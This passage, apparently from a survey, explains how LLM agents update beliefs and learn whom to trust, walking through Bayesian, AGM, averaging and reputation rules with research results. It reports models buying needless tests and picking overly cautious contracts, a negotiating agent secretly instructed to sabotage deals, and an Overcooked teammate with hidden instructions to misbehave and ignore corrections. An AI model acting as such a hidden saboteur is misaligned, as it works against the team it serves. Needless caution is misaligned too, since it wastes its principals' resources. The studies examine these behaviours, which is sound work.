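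Adding a reviewer doesn't necessarily correct a mistaken majority vote. In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents reading a shared feed of evidence accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether the group used majority voting or a judge with access to the original material.

### Revising a set of sentences

AGM theory, which the logicians Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, describes belief change without using probabilities. An agent's beliefs are a set of sentences, and it either accepts a sentence or doesn't. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (Bilgin, Sami and colleagues, 2025) summarises the three changes an agent can make. It can expand the set by adding a sentence, contract it by dropping a sentence without accepting its opposite, or revise it by adding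 a sentence and adjusting the others to fit. The agent should lose as little information as possible and, when it has a choice, give up the least entrenched sentences.

Suppose Alice believes that the apple is on the counter and that the counter is in the kitchen. If she accepts "there is no apple in the kitchen", she has to give up one of those beliefs. Counters seldom move, so she gives up the belief that the apple is on the counter. The odds calculation above covered a single sentence, so it didn't involve this kind of choice, which comes up constantly in plans and code.

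But standard AGM revision always accepts the new sentence. That suits a source whose word should override anything the agent believes, which is rarely true of a teammate. If Bob says there is no apple, Charlie says there is one and Bob repeats his denial, an agent that revises each time ends up agreeing with Bob because he wrote last, regardless of who looked or how reliable they are. Alice could instead add "Bob says there is no apple", as she did in her record. That sentence is certainly true, but AGM doesn't specify what she should then believe about the apple. Later versions of the theory let an agent reject a new sentence, but the agent still needs grounds for doing so. Here those would have to be the age, reliability and independence of the reports.

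### Averaging with teammates

Research on how opinions spread usually starts from something simpler. In DeGroot's model, each agent replaces its belief with a weighted average of its neighbours' beliefs. Friedkin and Johnsen added an anchor to the agent's starting belief. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, set out both rules, which fit into one equation:

$$b_i^{\text{new}} = s_i\, b_i^{\text{start}} + (1-s_i) \sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j^{\text{old}}$$

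Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight agent $i$ gives agent $j$, and $s_i$ is how stubbornly agent $i$ holds to its starting belief. Setting $s_i = 0$ gives DeGroot's rule.

If Bob had no opinion before he looked, his 80% reliability leaves him 20% sure that there is an apple. Averaging that equally with Alice's 90% gives 55%, while Bayes' rule gives 69%. Averaging also gives too low a figure when agents agree. If Alice and Bob had each started at even odds and independently become 80% sure of the apple, averaging would leave them at 80%. Bayes' rule would take them to 94%, because two separate looks are better evidence than one. Averaging also treats a copied opinion as new evidence. If Charlie copies Bob's 20%, the three-way average drops to 43%.

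The rule is still used because it needs no memory and can work well in large groups. When many agents each hold an independent noisy estimate, averaging cancels much of the noise. Golub and Jackson showed that a large society reaches the truth this way if and only if no single agent stays too influential as the society grows. Liu and colleagues doubt that LLM agents will meet this condition, because an agent with limited attention mostly takes in its most prominent sources. In their simplified model, when attention is narrow enough and everyone favours the same source, the group's estimate is no more accurate than one based on eight independent signals, however many agents join.

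Non-Bayesian social learning combines the two approaches. Each agent applies Bayes' rule to its own new observation, then pools beliefs with its neighbours:

$$\psi_{k,i}(\theta) \propto L_k(x_{k,i} \mid \theta)\, \mu_{k,i-1}(\theta), \qquad \mu_{k,i}(\theta) \propto \prod_{\ell} \psi_{\ell,i}(\theta)^{a_{\ell k}}$$

Here $\mu_{k,i-1}$ is agent $k$'s belief from the previous round, $L_k$ is the likelihood of its new observation $x_{k,i}$ if $\theta$ is the true state, and $\psi_{k,i}$ is its belief after that observation. The exponent $a_{\ell k}$ is agent $k$'s trust in agent $\ell$, and agent $k$'s trust weights sum to one. If Alice and Bob have equal weights, pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds 9 and ¼, which gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

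According to *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026), a rule of this form departs from full Bayesian reasoning only through imperfect recall, because agents treat a neighbour's current belief as a sufficient summary of everything that neighbour has seen. Alice would hear Bob's 20% and never ask what evidence it rests on. According to *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* (2026), agents that keep overwriting a single belief shouldn't be expected to match agents that keep track of the data they receive from each other. The loss may not matter in the long run, because all the agents eventually settle on the truth if fresh observations keep coming, every agent can reach the rest of the network, and some agent can tell the possibilities apart. But Alice has only one apple and a couple of glances at a counter, so this long-run result is of little help to her.

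### How LLM agents compare with the rules

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested a situation close to Alice's in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then told it that an adviser, another LLM with a stated accuracy, had given the same answer or the opposite one. The adviser was fictional, so they could set its stated accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. They then compared the model's final confidence with the confidence Bayes' rule gives. For example, a model that is 75% sure should fall to 56% and keep its answer when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees.

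The models gave opposing advice far more weight than agreeing advice, a pattern that doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. They were also less likely to change an answer when they could see it. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its original answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. So the same model can overreact to a teammate and also stick too closely to its own earlier answer, depending partly on what is in its prompt. The comparison with Bayes' rule measures whether confidence moved by the right amount, not whether the final answers became more accurate. The models, which also included GPT-4o and o1-preview, are well behind those of late 2026.

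In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (ICASSP 2026), Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues tested the two-step rule on networks of 12 and 23 agents, all running gpt-oss-120b. The agents had to work out which of three films their clues were about. In each of 15 rounds, an agent received a descriptive tag such as "crime" and updated the probability it gave each film, then saw its neighbours' probabilities and updated again. In the larger network, some tags belonged to the wrong film. The agents' beliefs stayed close to the rule's predictions throughout and converged on the right film, *Pulp Fiction*.

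That mainly tests fit and is only a limited check on accuracy, since *Pulp Fiction* was the answer in both networks. The prompts also helped the model by splitting each round into the same two steps as the equations and giving the neighbours' beliefs as probabilities instead of sentences. Firsova and colleagues assumed equal trust in all neighbours and didn't vary how reliable they were, so the result doesn't show what such an agent would do with one careless teammate.

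A model can also fit a group well while missing differences between its members. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) ran 2,560 simulations in which 48 agents, all on 8-billion-parameter Llama models, discussed whether a drug treats a condition. A simple model using each agent's current belief and the overall spread of opinion closely reproduced the level of consensus. In groups that mixed different language models, predictions of an agent's final belief were more accurate when they took into account which agent it was. The study measured how much beliefs moved and how far agents agreed, but not whether the agents were right about the drugs.

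### Giving an agent a number for its beliefs

Some designers write the strength of a belief into the prompt. Bilgin and colleagues gave each agent a "belief box", a list of statements with strengths from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and told it how open-minded to be on a similar scale. They describe the intended change as

$$v' = v + \lambda a$$

where $v$ is the old strength, $a$ the force of the argument and $\lambda$ the agent's open-mindedness. No software calculates this. After each round of debate the model reads the conversation and reports a new strength.

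Bayes' rule is also additive in logarithms, since the new log odds equal the old log odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio. But the likelihood ratio depends on the sender, while $\lambda$ is a property of the listener. An open-minded Alice gives more weight to every argument, whether it comes from Bob, who looked, or from Charlie, who is guessing. In the experiments, which used 46 ethical cases, more open-minded agents changed their minds more often, both towards the side that had won the original argument and away from it, but were no better at judging when to change.

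Bilgin and colleagues then had one agent defend the correct answer to a multiple-choice question against agents who all held the same wrong answer. All the agents began at strength 5 and maximum open-mindedness. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the lone agent had changed its belief after four rounds.

| Model | One opponent | Three opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4% | 15.0% |
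| Phi-4 14B | 18.0% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 0.6% |

On the multiple-choice questions, three opponents changed the agent's answer less often than one did. Bilgin and colleagues count their peer-pressure hypothesis as supported because group size made a difference, but peer pressure is usually expected to increase with group size. Results on the ethical cases were mixed. Phi-4 changed its belief in 35.2% of debates with one opponent and 47.0% with four, while Llama's rate fell from 15.2% to 8.3%. The lone agent always began with the right answer to the multiple-choice questions, so those rates measure only harmful changes, from right to wrong, and an agent that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly.

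*Belief Engine*, by Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, calculates belief updates outside the language model. The system extracts arguments from a discussion and updates the agent's stance with a log-odds rule. One setting controls how readily the agent takes up evidence, and another controls how strongly its starting view holds it back. Adjusting these settings reliably changed agents' behaviour, and developers can inspect a record of each change. On records of human debates, the system best reproduced people whose final views followed the evidence. This comparison tested how people's opinions moved and did not assess who was right.

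### Weighting messages by trust and doubt

A classroom simulation by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective-Graph LLM Agents for Simulating Uncertainty in Classroom Social Perception*, gives each message its own weight and checks the results against real data. The data came from 482 students in 12 middle-school classes who sat six exams. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B played the students and told each other how able they thought their classmates were. An agent's belief about a classmate has a mean $\mu$ and a variance $v$, which is larger when the agent is less sure. A message contains an estimate $\hat{s}$ and the sender's own uncertainty $\hat{u}$, and the receiving model scores the sender's credibility $\omega$ from 0 to 1. The update is

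$$\tau = \max\!\left\{0.01,\ \frac{\omega(1-\hat{u})}{0.3^2}\right\}, \qquad \mu' = \frac{\mu/v + \tau \hat{s}}{1/v + \tau}$$

Suppose an agent rates a classmate at 0.7 with a variance of 0.09, and hears 0.3 from a sender with credibility 0.8 and uncertainty 0.25. The message gets 0.6 times the weight of the existing belief, so the rating falls to 0.55. A less credible sender or a more uncertain message would have moved the rating less, which seems reasonable. If another student repeats the claim with the same weight, the rating falls again, to 0.48. The formula does not account for whether the two messages share a source.

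The agents' collective ranking of their classmates became less accurate over time. Its error (one minus the rank correlation with the real exam results) rose from 0.066 at the first exam to 0.124 at the sixth, even though each agent learned its own result every time. Repeated counting of the same gossip could explain some of the increase, but the study doesn't isolate that effect. Replacing the model's credibility scores with a simple consistency check gave a final error of 0.131, too close to 0.124 to establish much with three to five runs per version. DeGroot averaging did worse on the overall ranking, with an error of 0.154, but better at naming the top three students, with 36.1% correct against 27.8%.

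### Can current models do the calculation?

Shao and colleagues measured accuracy directly by giving models problems with an exact Bayesian answer. Each of the 2,976 problems had a starting probability and six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other ($\delta$). Three agreeing reports from one source gave as much evidence as 3 independent reports at $\delta = 0$, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and 1 at full dependence.

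On low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but two of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. Two smaller models, run without reasoning, did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies of a report as much weight as 2.9 separate reports. GPT-6 Luna often ignored the evidence, and about half its answers matched the starting probability.

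An instruction to count only the earliest report from each source helped Haiku when the reports were copies and hurt it when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, so their answers got worse whenever the later reports held any new information, because they ignored it. This is another rule that works only in some cases, depending on whether the reports are independent.

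The problems gave the models those facts. With the numbers, Opus and Sol had both matched the exact answer in all 998 problems. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words, Opus matched it in 319 and Sol in 435. The models couldn't be expected to match exactly without the numbers, and Opus's weighting was still reasonable, since at $\delta = 0.3$ it treated three agreeing reports as worth 1.86 independent ones instead of 1.70. Alice has even less information, because Bob hasn't told her how often he is wrong or whether he and Charlie have been talking.

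## Learning which teammates to believe

In the calculations so far, Alice knew that Bob was right 80% of the time. In practice, she has to estimate this from how often his earlier reports were right, then decide how to use the estimate.

### Keeping score

Suppose Alice has checked ten of Bob's reports and found eight true and two false. The raw rate is 80%, but raw rates are treacherous when there are few checks. After a single true report Bob would count as 100% reliable, and Bayes' rule would then make her believe anything he told her. The simplest remedy is to start the count with one imagined success and one imagined failure. With $s$ true reports and $f$ false ones, the estimate is

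$$\hat r = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

A new teammate's estimated reliability starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one true report. Bob's record gives 9/12, or 75%. If every possible reliability was equally plausible at the start, this estimate is the mean of a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each reliability is given the reports so far. Bob's curve is still wide, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With 80 true reports and 20 false ones, the estimate would be 79%, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

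The formula assumes that the reports Alice checked are typical of the rest. If she checks only the ones that surprise her, she will probably find mistakes more often than they occur in Bob's reports overall and rate him too low.

It also assumes that one number covers every subject. Suppose six of the ten reports were about which rooms Bob had searched, all true, and four were about food, two of them false. Separate counts give him 7/8 (88%) on rooms and 3/6 (50%) on food, so his report about an apple shouldn't change her belief at all. *Σ-Mem* (2026), a memory design for teams of LLM agents, keeps this kind of record for each teammate and kind of task, and updates it from outcomes. But each count then rests on fewer checks, and four reports are hardly enough to dismiss what Bob says about food.

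Finally, the formula assumes that Bob doesn't change. Some agent systems use a moving average instead, which favours recent behaviour:

$$\tau' = \lambda \tau + (1-\lambda) z$$

Here $\tau$ is the old trust score and $z$ is the latest result, for example 1 for a true report and 0 for a false one. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) sets $\lambda$ to 0.7 for a team of negotiating agents. It also tries a compromise, a beta count that multiplies all the old evidence by 0.9 before adding the new. The table applies the three methods, with those settings, to Bob's ten reports in two orders.

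| Order of Bob's reports | Plain count | Count with forgetting | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight true, then two false | 75% | 66% | 48% |
| Two false, then eight true | 75% | 79% | 96% |

In the first row, 48% is the most useful figure if Bob's camera broke after the eighth report, but it is much too low if he was just unlucky twice. Even if Bob's accuracy stays at exactly 80%, his moving average will also keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 17 points, however many reports Alice checks.

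### Using trust to choose whom to hear

A trust score can decide whose messages an agent receives as well as how much they count. In DySCo, which Gou and Liu (2026) present in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, six agents work on the same question, and each hears from only two others per round. The software picks senders that have a good record, are confident, disagree with the receiver and have something relevant to contribute. Each message arrives with its sender's trust weight, and the prompt tells the receiver to give trusted feedback more consideration. The final answer comes from a weighted vote:

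$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \sum_i T_i\, c_i\, \mathbb{I}[y_i = y]$$

Each agent $i$ votes for its own answer $y_i$ with weight equal to its trust $T_i$ times its stated confidence $c_i$, and the answer with the largest total weight wins.

DySCo solved 84.3% of 300 school maths problems, compared with 82.0% for a debate in which every agent heard every other, and it used less than a third of the tokens. Without the trust weights, its accuracy fell to 81.5%. It fell to 81.8% when senders were chosen by trust alone, so hearing from agents that disagree apparently helps. These differences are small, and all the results come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model.

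DySCo updates each agent's trust score with a moving average of a verifier's score and the agent's agreement with the majority, so an agent can lose trust for being right when everyone else is wrong. Gou and Liu also warn that an agent that is lucky early on may dominate the discussion. They suggest occasionally picking a sender at random to give the others a chance.

### Judging teammates without an answer key

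To keep score of its teammates' reports, an agent needs to know which ones were true. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to work this out themselves. The agent sees how each of its four peers answered five earlier questions, but not the correct answers. In one example, the question is when spring begins in the United States. Jack answers 1 April, Mary 21 April, Tony 21 May and George 21 March. An agent that knows the answer can give George a point.

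Simply putting this history in the prompt had little effect on small models. In a preliminary test with two peers, one always right and one always wrong, Zhou and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models by rewarding correct final answers. They then swapped the peers' roles, so the one with the perfect record was now wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done far worse after the swap, but when the models could read the peers' reasoning, their accuracy changed by at most 5.4 points. This suggests that they judged the peers' arguments and learned little from the history.

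Epistemic Context Learning (ECL) therefore splits the job into two calls to the model:

$$B = \text{LLM}(\mathcal{H}), \qquad \hat Y = \text{LLM}(B, Q, \mathcal{R})$$

The first call sees only the history $\mathcal{H}$ and produces a profile $B$, which in the main version names the most trustworthy peer. The second call gets this profile instead of the history, along with the new question $Q$ and the peers' answers $\mathcal{R}$, and produces the final answer. In training, the first call gets a reward of 1 for naming the right peer and 0 otherwise, and the second is rewarded for a correct answer. Keeping the calls separate matters, because when the researchers added the naming reward to a single-call version, accuracy on maths problems fell from 73.0% to 62.2%. The drop occurred because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

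They trained Qwen3 4B and 8B this way and gave larger models the two prompts without training. In the harder of their two main tests, one peer was always right and the other three argued for wrong answers containing small, deliberate errors. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, four of the five models tested named the reliable peer more than 90% of the time, and Qwen3 8B did so 82 to 87% of the time. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the two small models named the reliable peer 40 to 52.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and the larger models did so 85 to 92.5% of the time. The small models probably did worse because they couldn't answer the old questions well enough to judge their peers' answers.

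The next table covers the final answers on MMLU-Pro when peers gave their answers without reasoning. In the last column, the peer with the perfect record has started giving wrong answers.

| Model | Names the reliable peer | Accuracy without history | Accuracy with ECL | Accuracy with ECL after the peer turns unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 96.7% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.7% | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
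| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

GPT-5-mini would have scored 98.9% by copying the peer it named as trustworthy, but it scored 87.8%, so it often identified the right peer and still gave a different answer. Gemini 3 Flash made nearly full use of what it had learned about its peers, but its score also fell the most when the trusted peer became unreliable. An agent that relies more on a peer's track record gains more while the peer stays reliable, but it also loses more if the peer changes.

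On GPQA, ECL raised Qwen3 4B from 47.5% to 67.5% and Gemini 3 Pro from 90% to 100%. Qwen3 8B rose from 45% to 50%, still below the 52.5% it scored without peers. The test had only 40 questions, so each is worth 2.5 points. In the easier test, where one strong model and three weak ones all gave their best answers, the benefits for large models were mixed, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 90% to 85%.

A teammate that is always right is the easiest kind to recognise. Telling a teammate with 80% accuracy from one with 60% is much harder, since the weaker one has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least four out of five questions right.

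### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) examines how models combine a message with their opinion of its sender in Werewolf, a game in which some players have secret roles and the others try to expose them. The study tested 40 configurations of open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters. The models tended to accept accusations from players they already trusted, without considering that the accuser might be mistaken or lying. They also tended to shift towards accusations from players they distrusted. A small shift can be reasonable if the distrusted player is merely careless, but it makes less sense if that player is probably a werewolf, since werewolves benefit from accusing innocent players.

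Sarker and colleagues measured how much agents lose by not using what they know. Five agents negotiate over a project with five issues, each with four options. Each agent has private scores for the options and a private minimum score that a deal must reach. A deal passes with four of the five votes, and one agent secretly wants the talks to fail. The same agents play 20 games of up to 15 rounds, carrying only a trust score for each other agent from one game to the next. Every game has deals that all four honest agents could accept.

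The agents learned whom to distrust fairly quickly. In the main setting, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5 to 100% of assessments by the fifth game. The two models studied most closely, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, each did best with a different scoring method. The beta count was the safest choice, with at least 89% detection for both. In this method, the model only reports good and bad behaviour, such as keeping or breaking a commitment, and ordinary code calculates the score.

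Trust scores alone did not significantly increase the share of games that ended in a deal. Agents also needed instructions on how to use the scores when proposing and voting. In a setting with one tough negotiator among the honest parties, Grok agents reached a deal in 45.5% of games without trust scores and in 68.5% with scores and instructions. The same instructions with random scores produced no significant gain, so the improvement also depended on the information in the scores.

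The paper calls the shortfall the trust-agreement gap:

$$\Delta = \sup_{I'} \alpha(I') - \alpha(I)$$

Here $\alpha(I)$ is the agreement rate under instructions $I$, and the first term is the best rate the same model could reach with the same trust scores under any instructions. It is impossible to try all possible instructions, but any that work better than $I$ give a minimum for the gap. To find such a minimum, the researchers took the scores that Grok agents had formed without instructions and gave them to agents that had instructions. With beta counts, the agreement rate rose from 35.5% to 66.0%, so the gap was at least 30.5 points. In the setting with two tough negotiators, the gain from this replay was 3.5 to 8 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

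In most failed games, a proposal that every honest party could have accepted failed because one tough but honest negotiator voted against it along with the saboteur. This happened in around 90% of the failed games that Gemini agents played with trust scores in the two-negotiator setting. The honest negotiator had usually identified the saboteur, but it reasoned in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur would vote no anyway, which made its own vote the deciding one.

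Honest agents can also fall under suspicion, since holding out for a better deal looks a lot like sabotage to anyone who sees only the votes. When Gemini used a fixed scoring rubric, it ranked an honest party below the saboteur in about 10% of comparisons, and most of its low-trust votes concerned proposals from the tough but honest negotiators.

### When a check on a partner is worth its price

Alice needs to check some of Bob's reports to learn how reliable he is, but checks take time. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested whether models get this trade-off right. Their October 2026 study has 324 scenarios with three decisions each, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner or pay for a backup. Each prompt states all the costs and the rules that govern the partner's performance, so the best choice has an exact answer. It is the action $a$ with the lowest

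$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}[c \mid h,a] + \sum_o P(o \mid h,a)\, V(h,a,o)$$

where $h$ is the history so far, $c$ the immediate cost, $o$ the feedback that the action might produce and $V$ the expected cost of all later decisions if the agent makes them well. A test can reduce later costs only if some result would change a later decision.

GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three decisions in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models managed between 56.5% and 81.5%.

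Some models chose more protection than they needed. In one scenario, the best policy was to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even safer, guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to choose a safer contract after a failure than after a success, but both choices were one step too cautious.

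Models also bought tests they didn't need. In 32 scenarios the best first move was to skip testing, but Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. Together, the models bought 108 needless tests, 61 of which would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved the later decisions. In another case a test cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046, but every model except Sol bought it.

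Some models passed up information they could have gotten from ordinary work. Suppose two advisers each recommend a route. Booking both routes is slightly cheaper at first, with an expected cost of 1.837 against 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But if both are booked and the trip succeeds, the agent doesn't learn whose route was good. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected cost over all three decisions from 9.282 to 8.681. In 15 such scenarios, Sonnet 5 took the immediate saving 14 times, Claude Haiku 4.5 took it every time, and Sol never did. Sonnet bought the information every time in seven matched scenarios that offered it as an explicit audit, so its problem wasn't a reluctance to pay for information.

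Better estimates of the partner's state don't necessarily fix these errors. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities for that state. Haiku corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six and made three new ones.

### Catching a bad teammate in the kitchen

A score based on true and false reports will miss a teammate that speaks honestly and works badly. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, put such teammates into a four-player version of Overcooked, a timed game about making soup. Every player ran on GPT-5.4 mini. Two fetched ingredients, one sliced them, and one cooked and served. In three-quarters of the 720 episodes, Player 2 had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time, in one of three ways.

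The other players could consult snapshots of the kitchen, a log of everyone's recent actions and the team chat. When progress stalled, simple software prompted a player to speak but gave no reason, so the model had to work out what was wrong. Teams noticed the first two kinds of misbehaviour in the table after roughly 40 to 50 actions, and the third after 77. The percentages are shares of episodes.

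| What Player 2 does | A teammate blames Player 2 | A teammate blames Player 2 and describes the problem in the same message |
|---|---|---|
| Promises one job and does another | 90% | 61% |
| Takes over other players' jobs | 88% | 54% |
| Leaves ingredients on out-of-the-way tables | 97% | 31% |

Teammates can easily diagnose a broken promise by comparing what Player 2 said with what it did next. Misplaced ingredients are harder to diagnose because a teammate has to trace something like a missing tomato slice back through several steps. In 64 of 90 such episodes, players repeated the same request without adding anything about what had gone wrong.

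Player 2's instructions made it ignore corrections, so a team could recover only by working around it. When Player 2 broke promises, the speaker took on a job itself in 48.3% of the correcting messages, and output clearly recovered. Output hardly recovered when Player 2 misplaced ingredients. Heo and colleagues conclude that a message helps when it both names the culprit and describes the problem. That is plausible, but some kinds of damage are also easier to work around than others, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of the messages' wording.

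The annotators coded chat only from teams with a bad member, so the study has no false-accusation rate to compare with the 88 to 97%. It does show that suspicion can reduce output. When a second version of the prompt told players to name whoever was responsible for a breakdown, output in teams with no bad member fell from 8.0 soups to 5.0. Players treated ordinary delays as somebody's failure, and each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused.

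The accusing prompt made no real difference when Player 2 broke promises. It raised output from 5.0 to 6.5 soups when Player 2 took over other jobs, and from 2.7 to 4.8 when Player 2 misplaced ingredients. The last gain is uncertain, because teams with the ordinary prompt averaged 4.7 soups in the larger set of 90 episodes with misplaced ingredients. Even if the full gain of 2.1 soups is real, the prompt lowers output by 3.0 soups in teams without a bad member. In a mix of these two kinds of team, the prompt would raise average output only if more than 59% of teams had a member who misplaced ingredients.

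## Estimating what a teammate believes

Alice can use Bob's track record to estimate how often he is right, but to judge a particular message, she needs to know where he has been, what he could see from there, and what the others have told him. She can get this from a partner model, which is her running estimate of his beliefs, goals and next actions.

### From what Bob saw to what he will do

Alice saw the apple at 10:00, and Bob's denial arrives at 10:10. Suppose her notes also record that he was standing at the kitchen counter at 10:06. She can reason in four steps.

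1. What could he observe? He had the whole counter in view, six minutes after she did.
2. What had others told him? Alice had mentioned the apple at 10:02, so he knew what to look for.
3. What would he then believe? If the apple had still been there, he would almost certainly have seen it and believed in it. He doesn't, so it has probably gone.
4. What will he do? He will look for apples in other rooms.

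The first three steps give Alice a likelihood ratio for this message, which she can use instead of Bob's general 80% reliability. The table starts from her 90% confidence and assumes that Bob, standing at the counter, would be wrong 5% of the time.

| What Alice works out about Bob | If the apple is there, would he deny it? | Bob is probably | Chance of an apple after his message |
|---|---|---|---|
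| He stood at the counter at 10:06 | Rarely | Better informed | 32% |
| He looked at 9:50, before the shopping arrived | Yes | Out of date | 90% |
| He looked from the hallway, where a cereal box hides the apple | Yes | Mistaken | 90% |

If Alice had known only how reliable Bob is in general, she would have ended up at 69% in every row. Step 4 gives the same result in all three rows because Bob believes the same thing each time. Step 4 still matters because in the lower two rows Bob is about to search the house for no reason, and Alice can stop him.

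*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns the first two steps into a rule. An agent $a$ knows a fact $\phi$, written $K_a(\phi)$, if it has observed $\phi$ or received it in a message. Alice's knowledge that Bob knows $\phi$ is then written $K_{\text{Alice}}(K_{\text{Bob}}(\phi))$. The rule covers only facts, but Bob will also believe false things Charlie tells him, so Alice has to track those too. CoBel-World, described earlier, covers only the second step, because it infers Bob's beliefs from the conversation and not from where he has been.

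### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

Most tests of theory of mind ask a model what somebody believes or will do next, and stop there. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this ability literal theory of mind. They argue that what matters for an agent is functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt its own behaviour to the partner it actually has. They measure it by regret, the reward an agent loses over $T$ rounds compared with the best possible play against that partner:

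$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

Riemer and colleagues showed that LLMs that can predict an opponent's move don't necessarily use the prediction. People normally do, so testing one ability is a fair test of the other for people but not for LLMs. The models played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player choosing at random would have a regret of about 1 per round.

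| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had acted on them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |

The models could predict that the opponent would play Rock again, but they often failed to play Paper. Even when the prompt gave Llama 3 70B the opponent's actual next move, its regret was 0.238, nearly three times the simple program's.

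A model can also play well while predicting its opponent's moves poorly. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason at length before answering, had a regret of only 0.074 although it predicted just 63.7% of the moves. Against an opponent whose moves depended on the model's own, its regret rose to 0.906. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the mismatch between predicting and acting the knowing-doing gap.

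All of these models are old. Juneja and colleagues tested seven newer ones in May 2026, in a simulated house where each agent has private information, can enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. They kept a task only if agents could complete it when given everyone's private information, so failures should come from handling knowledge badly rather than from trouble moving around the house. At the end of each attempt, they asked the agents what their teammates knew.

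On the harder half of the tasks, the models passed the questions about teammates' knowledge in 45.0% of attempts on average and completed the task in about 5%. The figures were 44.2% and 3.3% for GPT-5.4, and 63.3% and 6.7% for Gemini-Pro. No model completed any hard task in all three attempts.

That gap exists partly because the program that wrote the hard tasks worked mostly from examples that current models had failed. On the standard tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both measures, while Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of attempts but passed the questions in only 27.5%. So literal scores are a poor guide to functional ones, but they aren't always higher.

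Juneja and colleagues read 40 of the failures and traced 37 to what agents knew and told each other. In seven, an agent had a fact that its partner needed but sent it only after the partner had guessed wrong. In one of these, the others had already put an object on the wrong cabinet and used up their messages by the time the right cabinet's number arrived. In eight more, an agent did the physical job but never made sure that the relevant teammate knew about it.

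### Matching how deeply a partner reasons

Alice has a harder time predicting Bob when Bob is also predicting her. Suppose they meet head-on in a hallway two people wide. Each can stay in the same lane or switch lanes, and they get past each other only if exactly one of them switches.

Alice's action depends on how deeply she reasons about Bob. At depth 0 she treats him as an obstacle and steps across. At depth 1 she assumes he is at depth 0 and will step across, so she stays. At depth 2 she assumes he is at depth 1 and will stay, so she steps across.

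| | Bob at depth 0 (steps across) | Bob at depth 1 (stays) | Bob at depth 2 (steps across) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice at depth 0 (steps across)** | Blocked | Pass | Blocked |
| **Alice at depth 1 (stays)** | Pass | Blocked | Pass |
| **Alice at depth 2 (steps across)** | Blocked | Pass | Blocked |

Two agents at depth 1 will stand facing each other indefinitely, each waiting for the other to move. Their reasoning isn't faulty, but each is wrong about how the other reasons, and more reasoning of the same kind won't help.

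Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, define the depths recursively. If $Q$ is the value of a situation and the actions taken in it, an agent $i$ at depth $k$ chooses

$$\pi_i^{(k)}(s) = \arg\max_{a} Q(s, \hat a_j, a), \qquad \hat a_j = \pi_j^{(k-1)}(s)$$

The agent predicts what its partner $j$ would do if $j$ reasoned one level less deeply than it does, then picks the best response. Two such agents coordinate well when their reasoning depths differ by one.

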